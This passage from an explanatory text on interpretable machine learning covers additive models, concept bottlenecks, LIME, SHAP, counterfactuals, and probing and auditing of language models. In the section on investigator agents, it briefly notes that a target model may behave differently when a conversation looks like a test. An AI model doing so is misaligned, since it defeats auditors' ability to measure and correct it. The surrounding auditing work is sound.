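Points for yes-or-no conditions are crude, and so is a fixed weight per year of age. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, notes that the risk of reoffending should fall with age and then level off, which no straight line can represent. A generalised additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

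log-odds = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_p(x_p)

Here f₀ is a fixed baseline, and each fⱼ is a function of one input that a reader can look at as a graph.

Suppose a lender uses such a model to estimate the probability that each applicant will repay, and refuses anyone below 0.5. One applicant's record shows several missed payments, and she proves that some of those entries are false.

| Part of the sum | Original record | Corrected record |
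|---|---|---|
| Baseline | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Income | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Missed payments | −1.9 | −0.9 |
| Total log-odds | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Repayment probability | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Decision | Refused | Accepted |

Each probability is 1/(1 + e^(−total)). The sum is the explanation, and the applicant can check it with a calculator. Baseline and income together give +1.4, so she would get the loan if missed payments subtracted less than 1.4.

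The individual contributions need careful reading, because adding 1 to the income curve everywhere and subtracting 1 from the missed-payments curve would leave every prediction the same. Developers usually remove this freedom by making each curve average zero over the training data, so that "+0.4 for income" means 0.4 better than average. Inputs that nearly always rise and fall together cause a related problem that is harder to remove. The data can't determine how much of the effect belongs to each input, and two equally accurate models may divide it differently.

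The traditional way to fit the curves is backfitting. The algorithm holds all the curves but one fixed, fits that one to whatever the others leave unexplained, then moves to the next, cycling until the curves stop changing. For yes-or-no outcomes, it does this inside a loop that repeatedly adjusts the targets and weights to suit log-odds. Newer versions use boosting, which builds up each curve from many small corrections. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) also describes versions that use a small neural network for each curve. Each network takes only one input, so a graph shows everything it does and nobody needs to read its weights.

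A plain additive model can't express that missed payments matter less for some incomes than for others. Adding pairwise terms allows this:

log-odds = f₀ + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σⱼₖ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

Each pairwise term is a function of two inputs, which a reader can inspect as a coloured grid. Suppose the term for the applicant's income and her original missed payments adds 0.6, which brings her total to +0.1, and she gets the loan. The sum is still exact, but missed payments now appear in two terms, so she can't work out the effect of correcting them from one curve alone. Twenty inputs have 190 possible pairs, so a model has to leave most of them out to stay readable.

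### Concept bottlenecks

All of these models need inputs with names. A photograph or an X-ray supplies only pixels, so a concept bottleneck adds a layer of named quantities in the middle. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the prediction as

ŷ = f(g(x))

The function g is a neural network that turns the image x into concept scores, such as how narrow the joint space in a knee is. The function f turns those scores into the final output, such as the severity of arthritis. Training requires examples that people have labelled with both the concepts c and the final answer y. Write ℓ_C for the loss on a concept and ℓ_Y for the loss on the final answer. Koh and colleagues compare several ways to train the two functions:

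- **Independent:** g learns to predict the concepts by minimising Σᵢⱼ ℓ_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ), while f learns from the true concepts by minimising Σᵢ ℓ_Y(f(cᵢ), yᵢ).
- **Sequential:** g learns in the same way, and f then learns from g's scores instead of the true concepts.
- **Joint:** both learn together by minimising Σᵢ [ℓ_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ ℓ_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ)].

In joint training, λ sets how much weight the model gives to predicting the concepts accurately relative to predicting the final answer accurately. As λ approaches zero, the concept labels stop influencing training and the model becomes an ordinary neural network.

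A user can also overwrite a concept. If a radiologist sees that what the model scored as a bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can change that score and run f again. This gives an exact counterfactual about the model, but not about the patient's body. Koh and colleagues point out that swelling may help to predict arthritis even if reducing the swelling would not change the disease.

The amount of readable computation varies. In the bird classifier, f is a single weighted sum over 112 attributes for each of 200 species. In the knee model, f is a small neural network, so a reader sees ten clinical scores with an opaque computation on each side. In both models, g is a black box, so an applicant or patient can learn that the model scored a concept highly but can't follow how it reached that score.

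The bottleneck can also lose information that the listed concepts don't cover. Some designs therefore add a side channel z, so that the prediction becomes f(c, z). This can recover accuracy, but the prediction then depends partly on unnamed information. Changing a concept score also becomes a less reliable test of that concept's effect on the prediction, because z may carry information about the same concept.

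### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin argues that developers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, such as those about bail or medical treatment, instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. Explanations "must be wrong", she writes, because an explanation that matched the model completely would be the same as the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation can also match most of a model's predictions while using different inputs. For example, if a model uses age and criminal history, which are both correlated with race, an explanation based on race could predict its outputs well even though the model doesn't use race.

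Like Leonelli's objection, this one applies to approximations, not to counterfactuals found by rerunning the real model. Rudin objects to those counterfactuals because a lender, for example, can't know which change would be easiest for a customer. It might tell her that $5,000 less debt would have got her the loan, when she would find it easier to get a better-paid job. A published formula would let her compare the options herself.

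None of this would persuade a hospital if readable models made many more mistakes. Rudin's answer is that for structured data with meaningful features, the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is often a myth. Her reason is the Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same crimes. Let F be the class of models under consideration, f̂ the one with the lowest training loss L, and τ a small tolerance. The Rashomon set contains

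every f in F with L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + τ

If this set is large and varied, it probably includes a model that people can read.

The best single prediction for the three debts of 1, 2 and 9 thousand euros is their mean, 4, and any other prediction θ raises the average loss by ½(θ − 4)². With a tolerance of 0.5, the Rashomon set therefore runs from 3 to 5. If "simple" means a whole number, the set contains three simple models (3, 4 and 5). If the mean were 4.4 and the tolerance 0.02, the set would run from 4.2 to 4.6 and contain no whole number.

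Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, make the argument precise. They call the fraction of a model class that lies in the Rashomon set the Rashomon ratio. In the debt example, if predictions may range from 0 to 10, the ratio is 0.2. If 1% of 100,000 complex models are good, and 526 simple models are a random sample of the 100,000, the chance that none of the simple models is good is only about 0.5%. If 0.1% of the complex models are good, it takes 5,156 simple models to make the chance that low.

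Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that simple models aren't a random sample, and they also prove a version of their result that doesn't assume they are. That version requires a smooth loss and a simple class that has a member close to every complex model. But the guarantee about performance on new cases depends on the error over the whole population, which nobody can measure, so a developer can't check in advance that it applies. They suggest treating similar performance across several standard methods as an indirect sign that a readable model is worth looking for, though only the search can show whether one exists for a given dataset.

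Rudin and her collaborators later explained why large Rashomon sets might be common. If outcomes are partly random, complex models tend to fit the randomness and do worse on new cases. Developers respond by choosing simpler model classes, where a larger share of models are good. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) reports that on 19 datasets, the share of good models fell as the model class became more complex.

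The statistician Leo Breiman, who brought the term "Rashomon" into this field in 2001, drew nearly the opposite conclusion, that accuracy generally requires complex methods. He also warned that two statisticians could fit equally good models and get different pictures of how the world works. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the company Fair Isaac, replied that his readable scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman called this an exception, but Rudin argues that it is the norm and that Breiman had compared complex methods with unnecessarily weak simple ones, such as straight-line models and trees that 1980s computers couldn't optimise.

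Breiman's warning that equally accurate models can give different pictures still matters for accountability. In the debt example, predictions of 3 and 5 are equally good. If the lender refuses anyone with a predicted debt above 3.5, the model that predicts 3 accepts the applicant and the model that predicts 5 refuses her, even though both models are readable. Rudin sees the choice between models as an advantage, because experts can pick the one that makes most sense to them. But people who read the formula can't tell from it why someone chose that model over the other.

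Rudin proposes that regulators ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Her weaker alternative would require organisations to report how well interpretable methods perform on the same task. The weaker rule may be easier to enforce, because an organisation can prove that it tried a readable model but can't easily prove that no equally accurate one exists. She accepts that too broad a ban could drive companies away. Readable models also take more skill and computing time to build, and it is hard to charge per use for a three-rule list that customers can copy.

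### Images and text

Rudin's theory is strongest for tables of named inputs with uncertain outcomes, such as whether a borrower will default. In 2025, she explicitly limited it to "noisy" problems. Recognising a chair in a picture is not noisy in her sense, because a picture of a chair always contains a chair. She accepts that very complex networks dominate image and language tasks.

But noise can't be the whole explanation, because the next word in a sentence is often uncertain, yet short formulas do not predict it well. The theory's other condition seems to fail here, since no known class of small, readable models comes close to what a large language model computes. Gao and colleagues likewise say that traditional additive models were insufficient for complex language tasks.

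For images, Rudin uses a looser definition of interpretability. She describes a network that compares parts of a photograph with stored parts of training images, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adds up the weighted similarities to choose a species. These comparisons are part of the actual computation. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) treats such networks as evidence that the Rashomon sets of image models contain interpretable members, because they were about as accurate as unrestricted networks. However, a neural network still computes the similarities, so a reader can see that it matched a bird's throat to a sparrow's throat, but not whether colour, texture or lighting produced the match.

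This supports a weaker conclusion than the one for credit scores: developers can make the last step of an image model readable, and sometimes lose little by doing so. Some are trying to extend the approach to language. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model with an additive concept layer inside it. Other researchers train weight-sparse transformers, language models in which most weights are zero.

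### Concept scores that carry hidden information

A concept bottleneck is useful only if each score measures the concept it is named after. Concept leakage occurs when the scores carry other information that helps with the final prediction.

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes an experiment in which a model had to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones using only two concepts, "this is a 3" and "this is a 4". With yes-or-no answers, every other digit gets "no" twice, so the model's final step can't tell a 6 from a 7. But neural networks usually produce scores between 0 and 1. If 7s tend to get 0.02 and 0.05 while 6s get 0.01 and 0.001, the final step can learn to separate them by these tiny differences, even though all four scores clearly mean "no".

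The same could happen in credit scoring. Suppose a model reads bank statements and gives an applicant 0.31 for "irregular income", but small variations in that score also reflect her neighbourhood. The displayed computation would be exact, but the label would mislead her about the real reason for the refusal, so she could prove that her income is regular without addressing that reason.

Information theory gives a definition. The mutual information I(A; B) measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let C be the true value of a concept, Ĉ the model's score for it and Y the correct final answer. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) says that a concept has task leakage if

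I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

A concept's score can carry more information about the answer than the concept itself does, and it can also carry too much information about other concepts. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) tested for the second problem using AUC, the probability that a score ranks a random case with some property above a random case without it. A score unrelated to the property should get about 0.5. Every concept score got more than 0.6 for all the concepts it was not supposed to represent. When the researchers left a relevant concept off the list, the scores carried even more information about it, with AUCs of about 0.75.

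Joint training encourages leakage, because the loss on the final answer also adjusts the concept scores. Koh and colleagues found a sign of this in a knee model trained with a low λ. Replacing its concept scores with the true values slightly increased the error, although the correction should have helped if the scores had represented the concepts properly. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that even accurate concepts can leak, so checking how accurately a model predicts the concepts may not reveal the problem.

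Forcing each score to be yes or no removes most of the room for hidden information. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), such models leaked little but started from much lower accuracy than the alternatives. Independent training also helps, because f learns only from true concepts and so never learns to exploit the hidden information.

Other designs, such as concept embedding models, represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of one score, which leaves room for more information. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) found that predictions of a bird's species were 5 to 16 percentage points more accurate when made from these lists than from the displayed concept scores, depending on the set-up. The lists therefore contained information about the species that a person who saw only the scores would have missed.

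A low leakage score does not by itself show that a model bases its predictions on its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured task leakage once for each of four designs. The standard bottleneck scored 0.052, the embedding model 0.098, and a design called ECBM only 0.002. But ECBM predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so its concept scores had little leakage partly because the prediction didn't depend on them.

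People disagree about whether leakage makes a model less interpretable. If the list of concepts is incomplete, some leakage may keep the predictions accurate. Leakage may be acceptable in a tool that helps birdwatchers, but it is much less acceptable when someone has to contest a decision by disputing a named concept.

### Readable formulas with unsound data

Even without leakage, a formula shows only how the model uses its inputs. The model computes the same −1.9 for missed payments whether the applicant really missed them or a creditor made a clerical error. She can catch that error because she knows her own history, but she is less able to judge whether the curve came from good data. For example, in a well-known model of pneumonia risk, asthma appeared to protect patients because hospitals had treated asthmatics more intensively.

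The labels can be flawed too. Rudin's rule list predicts arrests, which depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes, and its four lines don't show how far arrests differ from crimes. Koh and colleagues' bird data had a milder version of this problem. The attribute labels were noisy, so they took a majority vote within each species. If more than half the crows in the data were marked as having black wings, every crow got the label "black wings". A concept score trained on these labels may describe the typical crow rather than the one in the photograph.

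Models with fewer inputs leave less room for data-entry errors. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to assess the risk of reoffending, needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks have a 1% chance of mistyping each entry, independently of the others, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain an error, compared with 3% of forms with three.

Readable models can also help experts find bad data. Rudin worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York, using dispatchers' notes and cable records going back to the nineteenth century. Complex methods did no better than simple ones on this data. But power engineers could understand the simple models, and their comments helped the team correct the dataset and improve the predictions.

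## How one program explains another by probing it

When nobody can read a model, a second program can still run it on thousands of chosen inputs and summarise the outputs.

### Training a readable copy

One approach is to train a readable model, known as a surrogate, to imitate the unreadable one. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) introduced TREPAN, an algorithm that builds a decision tree from a neural network's answers. A decision tree is a flowchart of questions with a prediction at the end of each path. TREPAN runs the network on many inputs, finds the question that best separates inputs with different answers, and repeats this within each branch. It fits the tree to the network's answers rather than to the true outcomes, so a good tree also reproduces the network's mistakes. Since the network can label any input, TREPAN can generate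 extra inputs for branches that few real inputs reach.

Its questions can take an "m-of-n" form, such as whether at least two of these three conditions hold: more than two missed payments, an income below €20,000, and less than a year at the current address.

Fidelity is the share of cases in which the surrogate and the model give the same answer. If a tree has 95% fidelity, then for applicants in the other 5%, it explains a decision that the model didn't make. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026), which presents a tool for reasoning about decision trees, defines fidelity separately for the end of each path, which is more useful to an applicant than an average over everyone. But as Rudin's objection implies, even high fidelity doesn't show that the two models agree for the same reasons.

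A surrogate of the whole model also has to grow as the model gets more complicated, until nobody can read the surrogate either.

### LIME: a simple model near one case

LIME avoids that problem by imitating the model only in the neighbourhood of one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe a procedure with five steps:

1. Describe the case as a list of parts that can be present or absent, such as the words in a letter or the patches of a photograph.
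2. Make thousands of altered copies, each with a random selection of parts left out.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its score.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
5. Fit a weighted sum of at most K parts to the scores, and report its weights as the explanation.

Write x for the original case, f for the model, g for the simple one, z for an altered copy and z′ for its list of present and absent parts. LIME looks for the g that minimises

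Σ_z π_x(z) (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g), where π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

The first term measures how poorly g matches f, giving the most weight to nearby copies. D is a distance, and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. Ω penalises complexity, and here it is infinite if g uses more than K parts.

Such an explanation can show that a model reaches correct answers for bad reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that distinguished online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on unseen examples. For one post, LIME gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

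The size of the neighbourhood matters because a model's output does not always change at a constant rate. Suppose a credit model gives an approval probability of 0.9 to anyone with up to two missed payments and 0.3 to anyone with three or more. For an applicant with three, a version of LIME for numerical data might try two, three and four missed payments with equal weights. The best line through the results falls by 0.30 per missed payment. If LIME also tries one and five, the best line falls by only 0.18. Neither number describes the model, in which one fewer missed payment would raise the applicant's probability by 0.60 and one more would not change it.

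Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is highly non-linear even near the case, there may be no faithful explanation of this kind. They suggest measuring how well the line fits the altered copies and showing the result to the user. The choice of parts also limits the explanation. For example, removing patches from a photograph won't reveal that a model labels it "retro" because of its sepia tone.

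Another weakness is that LIME chooses the copies at random, so an applicant who asks for her explanation twice could get different weights from the same model. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to this because distant copies count for little, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

### SHAP: dividing a score between features

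In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) start from a different requirement, that the explanation add up exactly to the model's output. Their method, SHAP, uses Shapley values, a game theory rule for dividing a payment among players who earned it together. SHAP treats the input features as the players and the gap between this applicant's score and the average score as the payment.

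Let v(S) be the model's average output when only the features in the set S are known. SHAP reveals the applicant's features one at a time, notes how much each changes v, and averages over every possible order. With M features in all, feature j gets

φⱼ = Σ_S [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain j, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. The second is the change from adding j to S.

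Suppose a lender's model uses two features, income and missed payments. It gives an average approval probability of 0.70 when neither is known for an applicant. The probability is 0.80 when only her income is known, 0.40 when only her missed payments are known, and 0.30 when both are known.

| Order | Change from income | Change from missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.80 − 0.70 = +0.10 | 0.30 − 0.80 = −0.50 |
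| Missed payments first | 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10 | 0.40 − 0.70 = −0.30 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 0 | −0.40 |

The values add up as they should, since 0.70 + 0 − 0.40 = 0.30. But the zero for income is an average of two effects that cancel out, because income raises the score in one order and lowers it in the other.

If half of all applicants have a high income, a fifth have missed payments, and the two are unrelated, then the following model produces exactly the averages above.

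| Model A | Missed payments | No missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 0.30 | 0.925 |
| Low income | 0.50 | 0.625 |

The applicant has a high income and has missed payments, so the model gives her a score of 0.30. With a low income, she would have scored 0.50. A model might learn this pattern if people who miss payments despite earning well turn out to be especially bad risks. If the lender approves anyone above 0.45, she is refused because of her high income, although its SHAP value is exactly zero. Without the missed payments, her score would rise by 0.625, although their SHAP value is −0.40.

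SHAP divides the gap between the model's output for one person and its average output among the features. It doesn't predict what would happen if that person changed. The values also depend on who counts as average. For a model that is a weighted sum of unrelated features, Lundberg and Lee show that a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between the applicant's figure and the average figure. In the earlier toy model, which adds 0.13 per missed payment, the same three missed payments get a value of 0.26 if the average is one and 0.13 if the average is two.

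Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. The scores add up to the output, absent features get zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much to every combination of other features. This makes SHAP less arbitrary than LIME, which requires someone to choose the weights for nearby copies. But the proof assumes v has already been chosen, and people disagree about what "known" should mean.

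The usual version fills in the unknown features with values from randomly chosen people. This can create applicants who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job. Another version takes the values only from people who share the applicant's known features. This avoids impossible applicants, but it can give a large score to a feature the model ignores if that feature is correlated with one the model uses.

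Exact SHAP values also need a great many runs. Twenty features have over a million subsets, so software usually samples some of them. Kernel SHAP, the version that Lundberg and Lee designed for any model, fits a weighted sum to the samples as LIME does. It replaces LIME's weights with

(M − 1) / [C(M, |S|) × |S| × (M − |S|)]

where C(M, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. With these weights, the best-fitting sum recovers the Shapley values.

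### Counterfactual explanations: the smallest change that reverses a decision

An applicant who wants to know what would have got her the loan needs a counterfactual explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed these to help people understand decisions, contest them and alter future ones. The program searches for an input x′ that is as close as possible to the real input x but gets the desired output y′. State and colleagues give the objective as

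min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises missing the desired output, and d measures how far x′ is from the real case. Raising λ gives the first term more weight, so the search starts with small changes and makes larger ones only as needed.

The mathematics alone can produce silly advice. The toy lender scores an applicant at 0.05 + 0.13 × missed payments and refuses anyone above 0.40, so the smallest change that would get a person with three missed payments accepted is to have missed 2.69. Developers therefore add constraints, for example that missed payments must be a whole number and that age cannot decrease. REASONX accepts such constraints as part of a query and can also answer questions about a partly described case. However, it works on a decision tree. If the tree is a surrogate, someone still has to test the suggested change on the real model.

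The choice of d also matters because it determines whether €1,000 more income is a smaller change than one fewer missed payment. As Rudin objected, a lender can't know which change is easier for a particular customer, and offering her several different counterfactuals only partly solves this.

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes strong counterfactuals from weak ones. A strong counterfactual is the nearest input to the original that gets a different decision, so any smaller change leaves the decision the same. A weak one is any input that gets a different decision. Practical software usually searches near the original input until it finds one, so it produces weak counterfactuals. "Two fewer missed payments would have got you the loan" can therefore be true even if a smaller change would have been enough.

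Counterfactuals can also reveal behavior that a model's owner would rather not explain. In Model A, a search that is allowed to change income finds that the applicant would have got the loan if she had earned less. This is useless as advice, since earning less would change the model's input but not her chances of repaying. It is much more useful as grounds for a complaint, because the lender would have to defend a rule that refuses her for earning more.

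### What feature scores can't establish

Model A might seem like a contrived exception, but there are many others like it. Here is a second model for the same applicants:

| Model B | Missed payments | No missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 0.30 | 0.675 |
| Low income | 0.10 | 0.975 |

As in Model A, the applicant scores 0.30, the average is 0.70, and her SHAP values are 0 for income and −0.40 for missed payments. But a low income would have lowered her score to 0.10 in this model, while in Model A it would have raised it to 0.50. Nobody who sees only the score and the SHAP values can tell which model was used.

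Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem affects every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline, which is a comparison group or a reference input. A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's slopes along a straight path from the baseline to the case.

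The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around the applicant's value, and the baseline includes some values outside that neighbourhood. (The two-value tables above illustrate the idea but fall outside the formal result.)
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the local behaviour in question with simple bent-line functions elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but a class containing only linear models doesn't.

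The proof is easiest to follow for a model with one feature, where completeness forces the feature's score to equal f(x) minus the average of f over the baseline. Changing f only far from x can give that average, and therefore the score, any value without affecting the model's behaviour near x. So for any behaviour near x and any score, some model has both.

Suppose a user wants to tell from the scores whether raising a feature raises or lowers the output. Specificity is the chance of correctly accepting that it raises the output, in the worst case over all models where it does. Sensitivity is the chance of correctly detecting that it lowers the output, in the worst case over all models where that happens. The theorem states that

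specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip gets 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit. No way of reading the scores can guarantee anything better.

The theorem is a worst-case result. It doesn't show that SHAP misleads on every model or even on most, and training might tend to produce models on which it works. Bilodeau and colleagues respond to this possibility with two results. In a very simple family of models, f(x) = axⁿ − x with a drawn at random, the sign of the score disagrees with the direction of the model's slope more than a quarter of the time. In experiments on trained networks, SHAP and Integrated Gradients mostly performed close to guessing. The theorem doesn't cover the plain slope of the model at the applicant's position, which gives the right answer for tiny changes but can fail for larger ones.

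Their alternative is to define the question precisely and run the model enough times to answer it. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a feature that ought to be irrelevant changes the output by at least ε when it moves by up to δ. If the output never changes faster than L times the input, n random tries detect the change with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and never raise a false alarm. For a 1% change in output, a 5% change in the feature and L = 1, the formula gives a 92% chance of detection after five tries. The number of tries grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that roughly 20,000 runs give a chance above 90%. The auditor also needs a reason to believe the value of L, and for a black box this may have to come from the developer.

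### When one explanation says something about the rest of the model

Günther and colleagues ask more broadly whether an explanation of one case reveals anything about the model that the prediction alone does not. They start with all the models that might have made the decision and keep those that give the applicant the same score. From these, they keep only the models that would also give her the same explanation. The explanation is informative if this last set is less complex than the one before it. They measure a set's complexity by its Rademacher complexity, which is how well the models in it can fit randomly assigned labels.

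If the model is known to be linear, its score and slope at one point determine it, so the slope is highly informative. But if the model may also have tiny, steep wiggles, the slope at one point describes only a wiggle and is uninformative. Slopes and counterfactuals are both uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function. SHAP values are uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, because a deep enough tree can fit any sample of other applicants and still produce the required SHAP values for this applicant.

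SHAP, counterfactuals and slopes all become informative under stronger assumptions. SHAP needs only a shallow tree, and counterfactuals need only a limit on how fast the output can change. Slopes need a further limit on how fast the slope itself changes. A developer can also supplement a single explanation, for instance with a guarantee that explanations vary only slowly within a stated distance of the applicant. Günther and colleagues conclude that without some such assurance, current explanations of single cases are "meaningless".

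That is too strong for someone contesting a decision about her. They prove, for example, that SHAP is uninformative for additive models whose curves can be arbitrarily complex. But in these models, the SHAP value for missed payments is exactly how much her record raised or lowered the score relative to the average. She can dispute that number even if she learns nothing from it about the rest of the curve. A single counterfactual is useful to her in the same way. Their result is a bigger problem for an auditor who hopes to learn how a model treats everyone by collecting explanations of individual cases.

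Their analysis also includes an example that should worry a court. Suppose two inputs are always equal in real data. The usual version of SHAP mixes values from different people, so it runs the model on cases where the two inputs differ. A developer could change the model's outputs for those cases, and with them the SHAP values, without changing any real decision.

### Questioning a language model

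A credit model returns the same score every time it gets the same input, but a language model usually picks its words partly at random. If an auditor changes one word of a prompt and gets a different answer, the difference may be due to chance.

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, deal with this by comparing batches of answers. Their program runs the original prompt many times, replaces one token with a close relative, and runs the new prompt many times. It then turns every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that two wordings of the same medical advice count as nearly identical. The energy distance between the batches is

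2A − B − C

where A is the average distance between an answer from one batch and an answer from the other, and B and C are the average distances within each batch. If the replacement made no difference, A is about the same as B and C, and the result is near zero. Repeating this for every token produces a highlighted prompt. In one of their examples, a model gives legal advice and the highlighting falls on the person's name, which should have been irrelevant.

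This method finds sensitivity to single tokens in a prompt that someone has already chosen, whereas an investigator agent also chooses the prompts. An auditor gives the agent a question, such as whether a loan assistant treats applicants differently by nationality. The agent writes a first message to the target model, reads the reply and decides what to ask next, often over many turns. It can return to an earlier point and try a different message, or start again with one detail changed. With suitable tools, it can also pose as a customer, supply invented documents, or rewrite the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions. At the end it writes a report, usually with the conversations attached.

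Such agents can find behaviour that nobody thought to put on a fixed list of test questions. But the agent is also a black box, so the conversations attached to its report are better evidence than the report itself. A second auditor can send the same messages to the target and count how often the behaviour recurs. If the assistant recommends refusal in 60 of 100 runs for one nationality and 30 of 100 for another, with everything else equal, the result doesn't depend on trusting the agent. When an agent finds nothing, its report is much weaker evidence, because the agent may have asked the wrong questions, or the target may behave differently when a conversation looks like a test.

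An agent can also ask the target why it gave an answer. The reply is also generated text and needs checking like any other explanation.

A related method compares two models, such as the versions before and after an update. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying the internals of neural networks, describes an example by Kempf and others. A language model reads the two models' answers to the same prompts, groups the differences and proposes descriptions of what changed. This needs only ordinary access to both models.

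### Reading activations

People with access to a model's internals can examine its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output. The simplest tool is a classifier probe, a small model trained to predict some property of the input from the activations. For a list of activations h, a linear probe computes

ŷ = g(Wh + b)

where W and b are learned from labelled examples and g turns the result into a prediction. An auditor might collect activations from a loan assistant as it reads applications by men and by women, then train a probe to tell the two groups apart.

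If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about sex. But the assistant may use this information only to write "she" in its reply, not to make the recommendation. A probe is trained separately for its own goal, so it can pick up information that the rest of the network doesn't use. It can also rely on something correlated with the property or, if it is complex enough, learn patterns that aren't there.

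To check whether a probe is accurate mainly because it is flexible, researchers train a second probe on randomly assigned labels. The difference in accuracy between the two is called selectivity. If the first probe gets 95% and the second gets 90%, the first probe's accuracy mostly reflects its flexibility. Barez and colleagues also warn that a probe's failure doesn't prove that the information is absent.

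Finding out whether the model uses the information requires changing the activations and watching the output. Amnesic probing removes the part of h that lies along the probe's direction w:

h̃ = h − (hᵀw / ‖w‖²) w

If h is (3, 4) and w is (0, 1), the result is (3, 0). The auditor lets the model continue from h̃ and compares the new recommendations with the original ones. A change suggests that the model was using the information, though the removal may also have damaged something else. If the recommendations stay the same, the model may still have been using the information, because the network may hold a second copy elsewhere.

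Activation patching copies part of a model's activations from one run into another instead of removing it. The auditor runs the model on an application from a man, saves the part of the activations that the probe reads, and inserts it while the model processes an otherwise identical application from a woman. If the recommendation moves towards the man's, the model uses the copied part to make its recommendation.

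A probe finds only what its designer thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no list of properties. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation list from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂ and so on:

h ≈ b + Σₖ aₖdₖ, with most aₖ equal to zero

A common version minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus λ Σₖ |aₖ|, a term that penalises using many entries at once. Researchers then look at the texts for which an entry has a high aₖ and name the entry, for example "late payment". The name is a person's or another model's interpretation and may be wrong. Barez and colleagues list other known failures, including duplicate entries and dictionaries that differ from one training run to the next. An entry named "nationality" would raise the same question as a probe for nationality, and the auditor would have to change the entry and see what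 happens.

Some newer tools describe activations in sentences. An early one, Patchscopes, inserts an activation from one prompt into a second prompt that leads the model to describe what the activation contains. The model isn't trained for this task, so the description can be distorted. LatentQA trains a language model to answer questions about activations. Each training example consists of an activation, a question and the right answer. In one example, the researchers instructed a model to convey "triumphant hubris", saved an activation, and paired it with a question about how the assistant was writing its replies. Activation oracles extend this approach with more varied training data, so that they can answer questions about activations unlike those in the training set.

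A natural-language autoencoder doesn't need known right answers. One language model writes a description of an activation, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The closer the reconstruction is to the original, the higher the description scores. This rewards informative descriptions, but the second model might extract the information from odd details of wording that a human reader would miss or misunderstand.

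Fluent answers make these tools easy to use, but also easy to trust too much. An activation often contains enough information to reconstruct the prompt, so a tool could do that and then guess what a model would probably be "thinking" in response, without reading anything about the model's actual computation. Barez and colleagues report that recent studies found this problem severe and widespread. An applicant told that "the model was concerned about her missed payments" can't tell whether the tool read this from the model's computation or guessed it.

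### Who can run these methods

| Method | Access to the model | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate tree | Answers to many chosen inputs | Realistic inputs |
| LIME | Scores for altered copies of one case | A choice of neighbourhood |
| SHAP | Scores for many mixed cases | A comparison group |
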